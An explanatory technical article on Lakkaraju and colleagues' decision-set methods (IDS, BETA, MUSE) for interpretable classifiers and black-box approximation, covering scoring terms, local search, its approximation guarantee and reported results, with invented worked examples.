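# Decision sets as interpretable approximations of classifiers: Lakkaraju et al.'s method and its limits

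## Trained models, rules that imitate them, and how the match is measured

A decision set is a small, unordered collection of if-then rules that sorts cases into classes, such as patients into ill and healthy. Between 2016 and 2019, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues developed algorithms that learn decision sets from data. They first used the sets as classifiers, and later used them to imitate far more complicated classifiers, so that a person could read the rules and learn roughly how the complicated classifier behaves.

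### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier is a function that takes the recorded features of a case, such as age, blood pressure and smoking habits, and returns one label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm fits this function to training data, a collection of past cases with their true labels. A black-box model is a trained classifier treated only as a function from inputs to labels, regardless of how it works inside.

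Deep networks are hard to read because a very large number of numerical weights determines each label. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that these weights are often abstract and have no clear connection to the real world. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on features, and one small tree is easy to follow. Tree ensembles are hard to read because they combine the outputs of fifty or several hundred trees, and a reader would have to keep all of them in mind at once. Even a single tree can be too big. Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, give a tree with a hundred levels as an example of a model that nobody could call interpretable.

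There are two ways to respond. One can train a readable model from the start, or one can keep the black-box model and fit a readable approximation to its outputs. Burkart and Huber write both as minimisation problems, and the formulas are almost the same. Let w be a candidate from some class of readable models (trees of depth three, for example), let b be the black-box model, and let S measure the error between two labels. Then:

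- a readable model trained from the start minimises (1/n) Σ S(w(xᵢ), yᵢ), where yᵢ is the true label of case xᵢ;
- an approximation minimises (1/n) Σ S(w(xᵢ), b(xᵢ)), where b(xᵢ) is the label that the black-box model gives.

People approximate a complicated model when they want to keep its accuracy, or when they have no choice. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe the harder situation, in which an analyst has a model that somebody else designed, usually lacks its training data, and can observe only its decisions. Critics of approximation reply that for important decisions, a readable model should replace the black box.

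### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the model over all cases.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known local method. To explain a classifier's label for a newsgroup post, for example, LIME makes many copies of the post, each with a random selection of its words missing, and runs the classifier on every copy. It weights each copy z by exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original post x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs by weighted least squares, using only a handful of words. The user sees those words, each with a number showing how strongly it counts for or against the label.

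Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

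LIME has weaknesses even when explaining individual predictions. Later work disputes Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that it is fairly robust to sampling noise. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), different runs give different results, a good value of σ is hard to find when there are many features, and the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. Such sampling could, for example, produce a ten-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. *ABLE* (2025) treats stability under small changes as a requirement equal to fidelity, and names several variants of LIME that improve the sampling. Other variants replace the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists one, Anchors, which produces high-precision rules for individual predictions.

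None of these repairs turns a local explanation into a global one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter near one case may not matter overall, so they show the user several representative cases, each with its explanation. Lakkaraju and Caruana object that this does not make clear which local model applies to which part of the data. A global set of rules would make this clear, provided it is both faithful and short. Pedreschi and colleagues doubt that simple rules can be both, because global rule models tend to be either too crude to match the black box or too complex to read.

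### Rules in a list and rules in a set

A predicate is one test on one feature, such as "age at least 50". A rule joins one or more predicates with "and", and attaches the label that applies when all of them hold. Three invented rules will serve for the rest of this section:

- **Smoking rule:** if smoker = yes and age ≥ 50, then ill.
- **Exercise rule:** if exercises = yes, then healthy.
- **Age rule:** if age ≥ 60, then ill.

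A classifier can organise its rules in several ways. A decision tree is a flowchart in which each path from the top to an end point is one rule, and every case follows exactly one path. A decision list puts the rules in order and connects them with "else if". Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined it as a sequence of pairs, each made up of a condition and a value, where the output is the value paired with the first true condition. The last condition is always true, so every case gets an answer. Rivest suggested reading the early items as exceptions and the later ones as more general patterns.

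A decision set has no order and no "else". Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016), argue that this makes it easier to understand, and the age rule shows why. In a decision set it means what it appears to mean: anyone aged 60 or over satisfies it. Now put the three rules into a list in the order above. The age rule then applies only when the smoking rule and the exercise rule have both failed, so its full condition is:

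not (smoker = yes and age ≥ 50) and not (exercises = yes) and age ≥ 60.

The rule now covers only non-smokers aged 60 or over who do not exercise, but none of that is visible in the line itself. The reader has to keep four predicates in mind instead of one, and this gets harder with each rule further down.

The list's hidden negations are useful because they prevent two rules from competing for the same case. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that an unordered collection needs an extra procedure for conflicts. For example, a 66-year-old who exercises satisfies both the exercise rule, which gives "healthy", and the age rule, which gives "ill". A 38-year-old who neither smokes nor exercises satisfies none of the rules.

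A decision set gives a default label to any case that no rule covers and uses a tie-breaking function to choose between rules when a case satisfies more than one. In their 2016 experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class in the training data as the default. They broke ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score, which is high when a rule is usually right about the cases it covers and also covers a large share of its class. Depending on the dataset, 14% to 22% of cases were labelled using the default or the tie-breaking function. For decision sets that approximate a black-box model, Lakkaraju and Caruana changed the default to the label that the model most often gives to the uncovered cases, and broke ties in favour of the rule that agrees with the model most often.

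### Fidelity, accuracy, coverage and overlap

The table shows the three rules applied as a decision set to ten invented patients. Defaults and ties follow Lakkaraju and Caruana's conventions.

| Case | Age | Smoker | Exercises | Rules satisfied | Approximation | Black-box model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | yes | no | smoking | ill | ill | ill |
| 2 | 58 | yes | no | smoking | ill | healthy | healthy |
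| 3 | 67 | yes | no | smoking, age | ill | ill | ill |
| 4 | 35 | no | yes | exercise | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 5 | 42 | no | yes | exercise | healthy | healthy | ill |
| 6 | 28 | no | yes | exercise | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 7 | 66 | no | yes | exercise, age | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 8 | 71 | no | no | age | ill | ill | ill |
| 9 | 38 | no | no | none | healthy | healthy | healthy |
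| 10 | 45 | yes | no | none | healthy | healthy | ill |

Case 7 is a tie, and it gets the exercise rule's label because that rule matches the model in all four cases it covers, while the age rule matches the model in two of the three it covers. Cases 9 and 10 get the default label.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the approximation gives the same label as the black-box model. Here the two differ only in case 2, so fidelity is 9 out of 10. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the true label. The approximation is wrong in cases 2, 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10, compared with 8 out of 10 for the black-box model. Guidotti and colleagues note that both measures are calculated the same way and differ only in the target.

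In case 5, the model classifies an ill patient as healthy, and so does the approximation. This lowers the approximation's accuracy but raises its fidelity, as it should, because an approximation that corrected the mistake would misrepresent the model.

A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. The black-box model labels seven of these ten patients healthy, so a decision set with no rules, only the default label "healthy", would have a fidelity of 7 out of 10. The three rules raise that to 9 out of 10.

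Coverage is the share of cases that satisfy at least one rule, in this example 8 out of 10. Overlap is how often more than one rule applies to the same case. One can count such cases (here, cases 3 and 7), but Lakkaraju and colleagues calculate the share of cases that satisfy both rules in each pair, then average over all pairs. The smoking and age rules share one case in ten, the exercise and age rules also share one, and the smoking and exercise rules share none, so the average is about 0.07. Low overlap matters because a reader who finds a rule that fits a case need not check whether another rule overrides it.

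These aims can conflict. Dropping the age rule would shorten the set and remove all the overlap, but case 8 would then get the default label, so coverage would fall to 7 out of 10 and fidelity to 8 out of 10.

### Finding candidate rules and choosing among them

An algorithm has to pick the rules from a pool of candidates, because there are far too many possible conjunctions of predicates to try them all. The usual way to build the pool is frequent itemset mining, which was first used on shop receipts to find goods that customers buy together. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced the standard algorithm, Apriori. It keeps only combinations that occur in at least a minimum number of records, and it relies on the fact that every part of a frequent combination must itself be frequent. Suppose the minimum is three cases and we start with three predicates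 from the table. "Smoker" holds in four cases, "exercises" in four and "age ≥ 50" in five, so Apriori keeps all three. Among the pairs, it keeps "smoker and age ≥ 50", which holds in three cases, and drops "exercises and age ≥ 50", which holds in one, and "smoker and exercises", which holds in none. It doesn't need to count the combination of all three predicates, because that contains pairs it has already dropped. Attaching each of the two labels to each of the four remaining conditions gives eight candidate rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the minimum at 1% of the dataset. With 150,000 patients, a condition that fewer than 1,500 of them meet can never appear in a rule, however well it predicts.

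Choosing a good subset of the pool is still difficult, since even a thousand candidates have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. It helps that some ways of scoring a subset are submodular, meaning that they have diminishing returns. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a function f on sets as submodular if f(X + v) − f(X) ≥ f(Y + v) − f(Y) whenever Y contains everything in X and v is not in Y. The number of covered cases is a simple example. The age rule covers cases 3, 7 and 8, so it adds three cases on its own. If the smoking rule is already in the set, the age rule adds only two, because case 3 is already covered. If the exercise rule is there as well, the age rule adds only case 8.

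Bilmes also notes that a weighted sum of submodular functions is submodular if no weight is negative, so a score can combine several such aims and remain submodular. Finding the best subset exactly is still NP-hard in general, but a greedy method gives a good approximation when adding an element can never lower the score and the size of the set is limited. At each step, it adds the element that raises the score most, and it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee does not cover a score that also penalises long or overlapping rule sets, because adding a rule can lower it. Lakkaraju and her colleagues therefore used local search, which can remove rules as well as add them but has weaker guarantees.

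## Decision sets as classifiers in their own right, 2016

Lakkaraju and colleagues built their first decision sets from true labels, without a black-box model. Their method, Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), mines a pool of candidate rules, scores any subset of the pool with a sum of seven terms, and searches for a subset that scores well. The same procedure can approximate a black-box model if one trains it on the labels that model predicts.

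### Mining the candidates

Apriori, with its 1% minimum, supplies IDS with frequent itemsets (combinations of predicates, such as "smoker and age ≥ 50"), and IDS pairs each itemset with every class label. Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, a faster Python version of the method, point out that an older rule learner, CBA (Classification Based on Associations), keeps a rule only if a minimum share of the cases it covers have the rule's label. IDS has no such filter, so with six diseases every itemset produces six candidate rules. Normally only one of the six names the most common disease among the patients it covers, and the scoring has to remove the others.

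In *Diverse Rule Sets*, Zhang and Gionis (2020) object to starting from frequent itemsets. An itemset can be frequent because each of its items is common, and it may do nothing to separate the classes. They argue that rules built from such itemsets mostly capture redundant or well-known patterns.

### Seven terms in one score

Let N be the number of cases, M the number of itemsets and L the length of the longest candidate rule. The last column of the table shows how much each term changes when all three rules from the previous section (smoking, exercise and age) are added to an empty decision set. It uses the same ten patients and compares the rules' predictions with the patients' true labels.

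| Term | Formula | Aim | Change with the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, size | M − number of rules | few rules | −3 |
| f₂, length | L·M − total number of predicates | short rules | −4 |
| f₃, overlap within a class | N·M² − Σ cases shared by two rules with the same label | separate rules | −1 |
| f₄, overlap between classes | N·M² − Σ cases shared by two rules with different labels | clear boundaries | −1 |
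| f₅, classes | number of classes with at least one rule | no class left out | +2 |
| f₆, precision | N·M − Σ cases that each rule covers but mislabels | few errors | −3 |
| f₇, recall | number of cases that at least one rule covers and labels correctly | wide, correct coverage | +6 |

The smoking and age rules both cover case 3, and the exercise and age rules both cover case 7. Each rule mislabels one patient. Together the rules label six patients correctly (cases 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8), and each class has at least one rule. The changes in the seven terms add up to −4, so if the terms count equally, these three rules score worse than no rules.

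The overlap sums printed in the paper need one correction, because they also pair each rule with itself and so count every case it covers as overlap. With equal weights, that penalty would always cancel any gain from the rule in the recall term, and the empty set would be the best choice for any dataset. The paper's separate measure of overlap divides the same sum by the number of distinct pairs, so Lakkaraju and colleagues evidently meant to include only distinct pairs.

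### How the weights decide the outcome

The full score is λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λ₇f₇, where the user or a tuning procedure picks the nonnegative weights λ₁ to λ₇. Equal weights are not neutral. In the ten-patient example, they make the exercise rule alone the best choice among the three rules, with a score 1 point higher than the empty set's. The smoking and exercise rules together score the same as the empty set.

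If each patient is replaced with a thousand identical ones, the exercise rule alone gains 1,999 points, all three rules together gain 995, and the smoking and exercise rules together gain 2,997, which makes that pair the best choice. The proportions in the data have not changed, but the size and length terms count rules and predicates, while the overlap, precision and recall terms count cases. Conciseness therefore dominates in a tiny dataset and hardly matters in a large one. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' largest dataset, with 150,743 patients, one more predicate would lower the score by only one point at equal weights, while every candidate rule covers at least 1,500 patients.

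Filip and Kliegr say this difference in scale is why users struggle to set the weights by hand, and they suggest normalising the terms. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues also find the weights hard to interpret. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026), they replace the weights with direct limits on quantities such as rule length and overlap.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had a partial answer to this, because they set limits too, but used them to choose the weights. They held back 5% of the data for validation and tuned by coordinate ascent, which changes one weight at a time and keeps changes that help. The goal was the highest AUC (a measure of predictive performance, explained below) among decision sets that met five conditions:

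- an overlap of at most 0.10;
- at most 15% of cases uncovered;
- an average rule length of at most 10;
- at most 15 rules;
- at least one rule for every class.

The paper does not report the weights this produced, so other researchers have had to choose their own, with mixed results. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) set both overlap weights to 0.5, the class weight to 0, and the precision and recall weights to 1. It then varied the size and length weights together and kept the value that gave the best accuracy on the test data. On a dataset about liver disorders, the best decision set IDS produced had no rules and an accuracy of 51%.

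### Smooth Local Search

Each rule adds a fixed penalty under the size, length and precision terms. The overlap penalty for adding a rule grows with the set, because the new rule can overlap with more existing rules. The rewards for covering new cases and new classes shrink, as in the earlier coverage example. A rule's net contribution therefore never increases as the set grows, so the score is submodular.

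Lakkaraju and colleagues searched for a high score using Smooth Local Search (SLS), an algorithm from Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák's *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions* (2009). SLS judges each rule by its average effect on many random sets rather than on one particular set. Let n be the number of candidate rules and OPT an estimate of the best possible score.

1. Start with an empty working set A.
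2. Draw random sets of rules. Each candidate in A enters a draw with probability 2/3, and each candidate outside A with probability 1/3.
3. For each candidate, estimate the average difference between the score with it and the score without it.
4. If a candidate outside A gains more than 2·OPT/n² on average, add it to A. If a candidate in A loses more than 2·OPT/n² on average, remove it. After any change, go back to step 2.
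5. When nothing changes any more, produce two results: one more random draw with the same probabilities, and the set of all candidates outside A. Return whichever scores higher.

Feige and colleagues proved that the expected score of the result is at least 2/5 of the maximum, minus an amount that vanishes as n grows. The proof needs a submodular function that is never negative, which is why IDS subtracts its penalties from large constants. (The constants are in fact slightly too small. They count itemsets, while the candidates are pairs of an itemset and a label, so some terms could still drop below zero. Counting the pairs would repair this and make the constants larger still.)

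SLS was no longer the best known algorithm for such functions in 2016, although Lakkaraju and colleagues described it that way. A randomised algorithm published in 2012 guarantees 1/2 of the optimal value, which is the best possible guarantee, according to *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Dobzinski and Mor, 2015).

### What the 2/5 guarantee is worth

Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that IDS finds a "globally near-optimal" set of rules. A small example shows how little the theorem supports this. Take 1,000 cases, 100 itemsets, a maximum rule length of 3, two classes and all weights equal to 1. The empty set has no penalties and no rewards, so it scores the sum of the constants:

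100 + 300 + 10,000,000 + 10,000,000 + 0 + 100,000 + 0 = 20,100,400.

Rules can raise this score only through the class term, which adds at most 2 points, and the recall term, which adds at most 1,000, so no set can score above 20,101,402. The empty set, which gives every case the default label, therefore scores at least 99.995% of the maximum.

Two fifths of the maximum is about 8.04 million points, and any choice of up to 150 of the 200 candidates scores more than that, so it satisfies the guarantee however bad it is. In the worst case, 150 rules would each cover all 1,000 cases and mislabel every one. They would lose 11,175,000 points for their 11,175 pairs, 150,000 for errors and 600 for size and length, which leaves a score of about 8.77 million. The better algorithm from 2012 would not help, because the empty set also scores at least half the maximum.

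Changing the weights does not make the guarantee useful either. Lowering the empty set's score to below two fifths of the optimum by reducing the overlap penalty would require dropping the precision term and setting the overlap weights to about 0.00001. Two rules that both covered all 1,000 cases would then lose only 0.01 points for overlapping.

Measuring scores from the empty set upwards would make the useful range run from 0 to 1,002, but the theorem would no longer apply, because a badly overlapping set would have a negative score. Feige and colleagues note that for submodular functions without restrictions, even deciding whether the maximum is above zero is NP-hard, so no efficient approximation algorithm can exist. They suggest subtracting the function's minimum instead, but here the minimum is far below the score of the empty set. If two candidates share 50 cases on average, taking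 all 200 candidates lowers the score by 995,000 points through overlap alone, and after the subtraction the empty set would still reach about 99.9% of the maximum.

Zhang and Gionis avoid the constants by rewarding distance between rules instead of penalising overlap, and by capping the number of rules. The empty set then scores zero, so a guarantee of half the maximum constrains the quality of the rules.

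None of this shows that IDS finds bad rules, because constants do not change which set scores highest, and a search that compares sets uses only the differences between their scores. The code that Lakkaraju and colleagues released also contains a simpler, deterministic local search, which adds or removes a rule if that raises the score by more than a factor of 1 + ε/n². With ε = 0.05, the value used in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, a rule in the example has to raise the score by about 25 points to be added, which a rule that correctly covers 200 patients easily does.

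SLS as published behaves differently because its threshold depends on the inflated total. In the example, 2·OPT/n² is about 1,005 points. A rule can gain at most 999, by correctly covering all 1,000 cases, adding a class, and losing 1 point each for its size and its single predicate. If the estimates are accurate, no rule ever enters A, so the algorithm stops at once and chooses between a random third of the candidates, about 67 rules, and all 200 of them. More candidates would not help, since OPT and n² both grow with the square of the number of itemsets. For K classes and equal weights, the threshold stays near 4N/K², which for six diseases is a ninth of all the patients.

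The weights therefore affect the search as well as the goal. If the overlap weights in the example drop to 0.01, the threshold falls to about 15 points and SLS can separate good rules from bad ones, although the empty set still has 99.7% of the maximum score. The 12-rule sets that Lakkaraju and colleagues report are almost certainly not random thirds of a large pool, so either their tuned weights must have been far from equal or their program must have differed from the published algorithm.

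Other papers report results consistent with this arithmetic. Filip and Kliegr found that repeated runs of SLS could return quite different sets, which also makes the weights harder to tune. *QCBA* (2017), which introduced a method for refining rule-based classifiers, tested IDS on 22 datasets, with pools of 50 candidate rules and all seven weights set to 1. IDS kept 14.2 rules on average, compared with about 17 for a random third of the pool, and its average accuracy was 60%. The refinement steps then removed half or more of the rules and raised accuracy to 64%. A near-optimal choice should have left less to remove, though this doesn't prove the sets were random.

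### Results on bail, school and medical records

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested IDS on three datasets. The first covers 86,152 defendants released on bail, who went on to commit a violent crime, commit a non-violent crime, miss a court date or do none of these. The second covers 21,713 school students, who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out. The third covers 150,743 patients with asthma, diabetes, depression, lung cancer, leukaemia or myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

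Lakkaraju et al. measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a given class, this is the probability, here given as a percentage, that a classifier scores a random member of the class higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. IDS scores a case by the precision of the rule that labelled it, so a set of a dozen rules can produce only a few distinct scores.

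| Method | Bail | Students | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, 50 trees | 71.23 | 77.18 | 64.21 |
| CN2 | 71.02 | 76.36 | 64.78 |
| Random forest, 50 trees | 70.87 | 77.12 | 63.92 |
| CBA | 70.68 | 76.02 | 63.03 |
| Single decision tree | 70.08 | 75.31 | 63.28 |
| IDS | 69.78 | 75.12 | 61.19 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 67.18 | 72.54 | 59.18 |
| Logistic regression | 66.39 | 73.76 | 60.02 |

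IDS ranks sixth of eight on every dataset, but it trails the random forest by only 1.09, 2.00 and 2.73 points. Lakkaraju and colleagues found no significant difference between IDS and CBA, CN2 or the decision tree on the bail and student data, but found that IDS did slightly worse on the medical data.

The comparison is an easier test for decision sets than it looks, because no method predicts these outcomes well. On the medical data, even the best method is less than 15 points above guessing, so a complicated model has little room to outperform a simple one. CN2, a rule learner from 1989 that can produce unordered rules, beats the random forest on two of the three datasets. Filip and Kliegr report that the datasets are not public, so others cannot rerun the tests.

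Where IDS stands out is in the shape of its rules. On the medical data:

| Method | Rules | Mean rule length | Cases uncovered | Overlap | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 12 | 3.17 | 13% | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
| Bayesian decision lists | 11 | 8.46 | 18% | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| CBA | 32 | 8.60 | 14% | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| CN2 | 38 | 9.78 | 14% | 0.12 | 6 of 6 |

For the two kinds of decision list (Bayesian decision lists and CBA), Lakkaraju and colleagues count all the predicates in earlier rules towards the length of a later one, because a reader has to rule those out first. The Bayesian list has 11 rules with an average length of 8.46, which works out to about 1.4 predicates per line if the lines are equally long, so its printed lines are probably shorter than those of the decision set. The figure for CBA can't come from the stated formula. With 32 rules of at least one predicate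 each, the average would be at least 16.5, unless repeated predicates count only once.

CN2's rules were long partly because of its settings. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed it up to ten predicates per rule, and it used nearly all of them. A lower limit might have shortened the rules and reduced AUC somewhat, but they report no such run. By contrast, they tuned IDS with a procedure that discarded sets with too many rules, too much overlap or too many uncovered cases.

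The rules leave 13% of patients uncovered, far below the 65% average that Antony and colleagues later measured for IDS on other datasets. Adding the overlap of 0.09 gives 22%, the top of the 14% to 22% range that Lakkaraju and colleagues report for cases needing the default label or the tie-breaking function. This sum assumes that 9% of patients satisfy more than one rule. Lakkaraju and colleagues define overlap as an average over all pairs of rules, but 12 rules form 66 pairs, so the average patient would then fall into about six overlapping pairs, which is much less plausible.

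### What readability costs

To find out what each term in the score contributes, Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the terms one or two at a time and learned a new decision set from the medical data each time.

| Terms removed | AUC | Rules | Mean rule length | Cases uncovered | Overlap | Diseases with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.19 | 12 | 3.17 | 13% | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
| size and length | 63.64 | 14 | 6.88 | 13% | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
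| both overlap terms | 61.02 | 11 | 3.54 | 14% | 0.16 | 6 of 6 |
| classes | 59.28 | 10 | 3.09 | 15% | 0.01 | 5 of 6 |
| precision | 51.26 | 12 | 3.19 | 19% | 0.09 | 6 of 6 |
| recall | 53.38 | 11 | 3.18 | 14% | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |

In the ablation, removing the size and length terms, which keep the decision set concise, raises AUC by 2.45 points and closes about 90% of the gap to the random forest. It also increases the total number of predicates in the set from about 38 to about 96. Whether the gain justifies the larger set depends on who will read the rules and how much harm a wrong label would do.

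Keeping overlap low, on the other hand, does not seem to reduce AUC. Removing the overlap terms raises overlap from 0.09 to 0.16 and leaves AUC almost unchanged. The term that requires a rule for every class even appears to raise AUC. Without it, the decision set has no rule for myelofibrosis and AUC falls by almost two points. Lakkaraju and colleagues give no error margins for these figures, which come from a single dataset, so the smaller differences may be noise.

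The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the formulas. Without the recall term, only the class term increases when a rule is added, and only for the first rule for each disease. If size or length still has any weight, the highest-scoring set has at most six rules, but the reported set has 11. Either the search stopped well short of the maximum score, or the tuned penalties had almost no effect.

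When the precision term is removed, the share of uncovered cases rises from 13% to 19%. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain this by saying that the term ensures coverage. But in their formula it can only discourage coverage, since each additional rule can add errors but never remove any. The ablation therefore shows how the method behaved as they ran it, and is weaker evidence about what the written objective would favour.

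### Forty-seven students read the rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people understand decision sets. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and showed each either the IDS decision set or a Bayesian decision list, both learned from the medical data. Every student answered ten true/false questions and wrote two descriptions of what characterises patients with a given disease.

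A typical true/false question named a few attributes of a patient, such as smoking and a respiratory illness, and asked whether one could be absolutely sure that the patient had lung cancer. The right answer was no if the rule also required the patient to be at least 50. Two evaluators judged the written descriptions independently and agreed on 89% of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues excluded the descriptions on which the evaluators disagreed.

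| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | correct | 81% | 17% |
| Descriptions | time | 113 s | 397 s |
| Descriptions | words | 31 | 121 |
| True/false questions | correct | 97% | 82% |
| True/false questions | time | 28 s | 36 s |

The gap in correct descriptions is more than seven times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The mistakes also suggest that the list's structure was a problem, since students who read it often forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones fail, or described one disease as the absence of another. Readers of either model sometimes explained only one of several rules for a disease.

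The speed results are less certain. On the true/false questions, the eight-second difference is only about twice its standard error. The times and word counts for descriptions include only correct descriptions. If half the students saw the list, its figures are based on about eight correct descriptions out of about 47.

The grading also favoured decision sets. A full description of a disease in a decision list has to include the negations of the earlier rules. Decision sets have hidden conditions too, because a patient who satisfies a lung cancer rule may also satisfy a depression rule with a higher F1 score, and so be labelled "depression". The published grading guideline mentions "and", "or" and "else", but not the tie-breaking function, so a student could apparently ignore ties and still get full marks.

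Data mining students already know how to read logical conditions. Doctors and judges, the method's intended users, might do worse with both models, and the gap between the two models could be larger or smaller. The questions tested whether readers could work out what the model would predict, not whether they could spot its errors or make better decisions with it.

The two models also came from different learning algorithms, and one had rules for six diseases while the other had rules for four. Writing a single classifier in both forms would have isolated the effect of the "else". The students did not see a decision tree, a CBA list or CN2 rules. CN2 would have been the most informative of these, because its rules also had no "else" but were three times as long as those of IDS, and there were three times as many. Comparing the two could have shown how much the conciseness terms in IDS help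 a reader.

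## Two-level decision sets that approximate a trained model, 2017 to 2019

When IDS approximates a black-box model, it produces one flat set of rules for the whole population, and the user cannot choose which features appear in it. A doctor who wants to know how the model classifies smokers may find that no rule mentions smoking.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) addressed this with BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations), described in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* and presented at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. BETA sorts its rules into groups, each for one part of the population, and lets the user choose the features that define the groups. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) published essentially the same method as MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) in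 *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. They kept the definitions, formulas and search algorithm, and added a longer proof, a procedure for tuning the weights and tests on two more datasets. They also shifted the emphasis from explaining a model as a whole to showing how its behaviour differs between groups of cases that interest the user.

### Four aims

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues set out four aims:

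- **Fidelity:** the approximation should give the same label as the black-box model for most cases, and ideally for all of them.
- **Unambiguity:** it should offer a single reason for each label, so that a reader always knows which rule applies.
- **Interpretability:** it should be small as well as readable in form, because people can follow only so many rules and predicates.
- **Interactivity:** users should be able to ask about the features they care about, such as how the model treats patients over 50 compared with patients under 30.

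The optimisation problem includes measures of fidelity, unambiguity and interpretability, but none of interactivity. Instead, the user's choice of features restricts the candidate rules before the search begins.

### Rules within subspaces

A two-level decision set is a collection of rules, each written as a triple (q, s, c). The subspace descriptor q is a conjunction of predicates that marks out part of the population, such as "age at least 50". The inner condition s is another conjunction, and c is a label. A case satisfies a rule when q and s both hold. Rules with the same descriptor are grouped beneath it, forming a small decision set for each subspace. Defaults and ties work as in the earlier example of ten patients.

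The 2017 paper includes an example decision set that approximates a deep neural network for predicting depression. One descriptor covers men under 50, another covers women aged 50 or over, and each has two rules beneath it. One of the rules for men under 50 classifies a patient with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy as healthy.

Three more rules are listed under "Default", a category that the formal definition does not include. If these rules apply to everybody, they overlap with the others. For example, a 40-year-old man with past depression, a family history of depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness would satisfy one rule under his own descriptor and another under "Default". If they apply only to people outside the two descriptors, "Default" is an "else" and brings back the hidden negations that decision sets were meant to avoid.

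A two-level decision set can express only what a flat one can, since the label depends only on whether q and s both hold. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the nesting helps the algorithm reach higher fidelity with fewer and shorter rules. The two-level form does have a larger pool of candidate rules, because Apriori supplies the conjunctions for both levels, with the usual 1% minimum, and the algorithm can pair any descriptor with any inner condition. With 100 conjunctions and two labels, IDS has 200 candidate rules, while BETA has 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000. The minimum applies to each conjunction separately, so a pair can cover far fewer than 1% of cases, or none.

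### A worked example

Take a hundred invented patients and a black-box model that labels 42 of them ill:

| Age | Smoker | Exercises | Patients | Labelled ill by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or over | yes | yes | 8 | 7 |
| 50 or over | yes | no | 14 | 13 |
| 50 or over | no | yes | 18 | 1 |
| 50 or over | no | no | 10 | 2 |
| under 50 | yes | yes | 8 | 1 |
| under 50 | yes | no | 12 | 10 |
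| under 50 | no | yes | 20 | 0 |
| under 50 | no | no | 10 | 8 |

The approximation has four rules under two age descriptors. A disagreement is a case that the rule covers but that the model labels differently.

| Rule | Descriptor q | Inner condition s | Label c | Cases covered | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | age ≥ 50 | smoker = yes | ill | 22 | 2 |
| Older exercisers | age ≥ 50 | exercises = yes | healthy | 26 | 8 |
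| Younger non-exercisers | age < 50 | exercises = no | ill | 22 | 4 |
| Younger exercisers | age < 50 | exercises = yes | healthy | 28 | 1 |

BETA and MUSE describe such a set with eight measures. The width of a conjunction is the number of predicates in it.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Σᵢ cases that satisfy qᵢ and sᵢ but that the model does not label cᵢ | 2 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 15 |
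| Rule overlap | Σᵢ Σⱼ (j ≠ i) cases that satisfy both rule i and rule j | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Cover | cases that satisfy at least one rule | 90 |
| Number of predicates | Σᵢ (width of qᵢ + width of sᵢ) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| Feature overlap | Σ over distinct descriptors q, Σᵢ features that occur in both q and sᵢ | 0 |
| Size | number of rules | 4 |
| Maximum width | greatest width of any single q or s | 1 |
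| Number of descriptors | number of distinct q | 2 |

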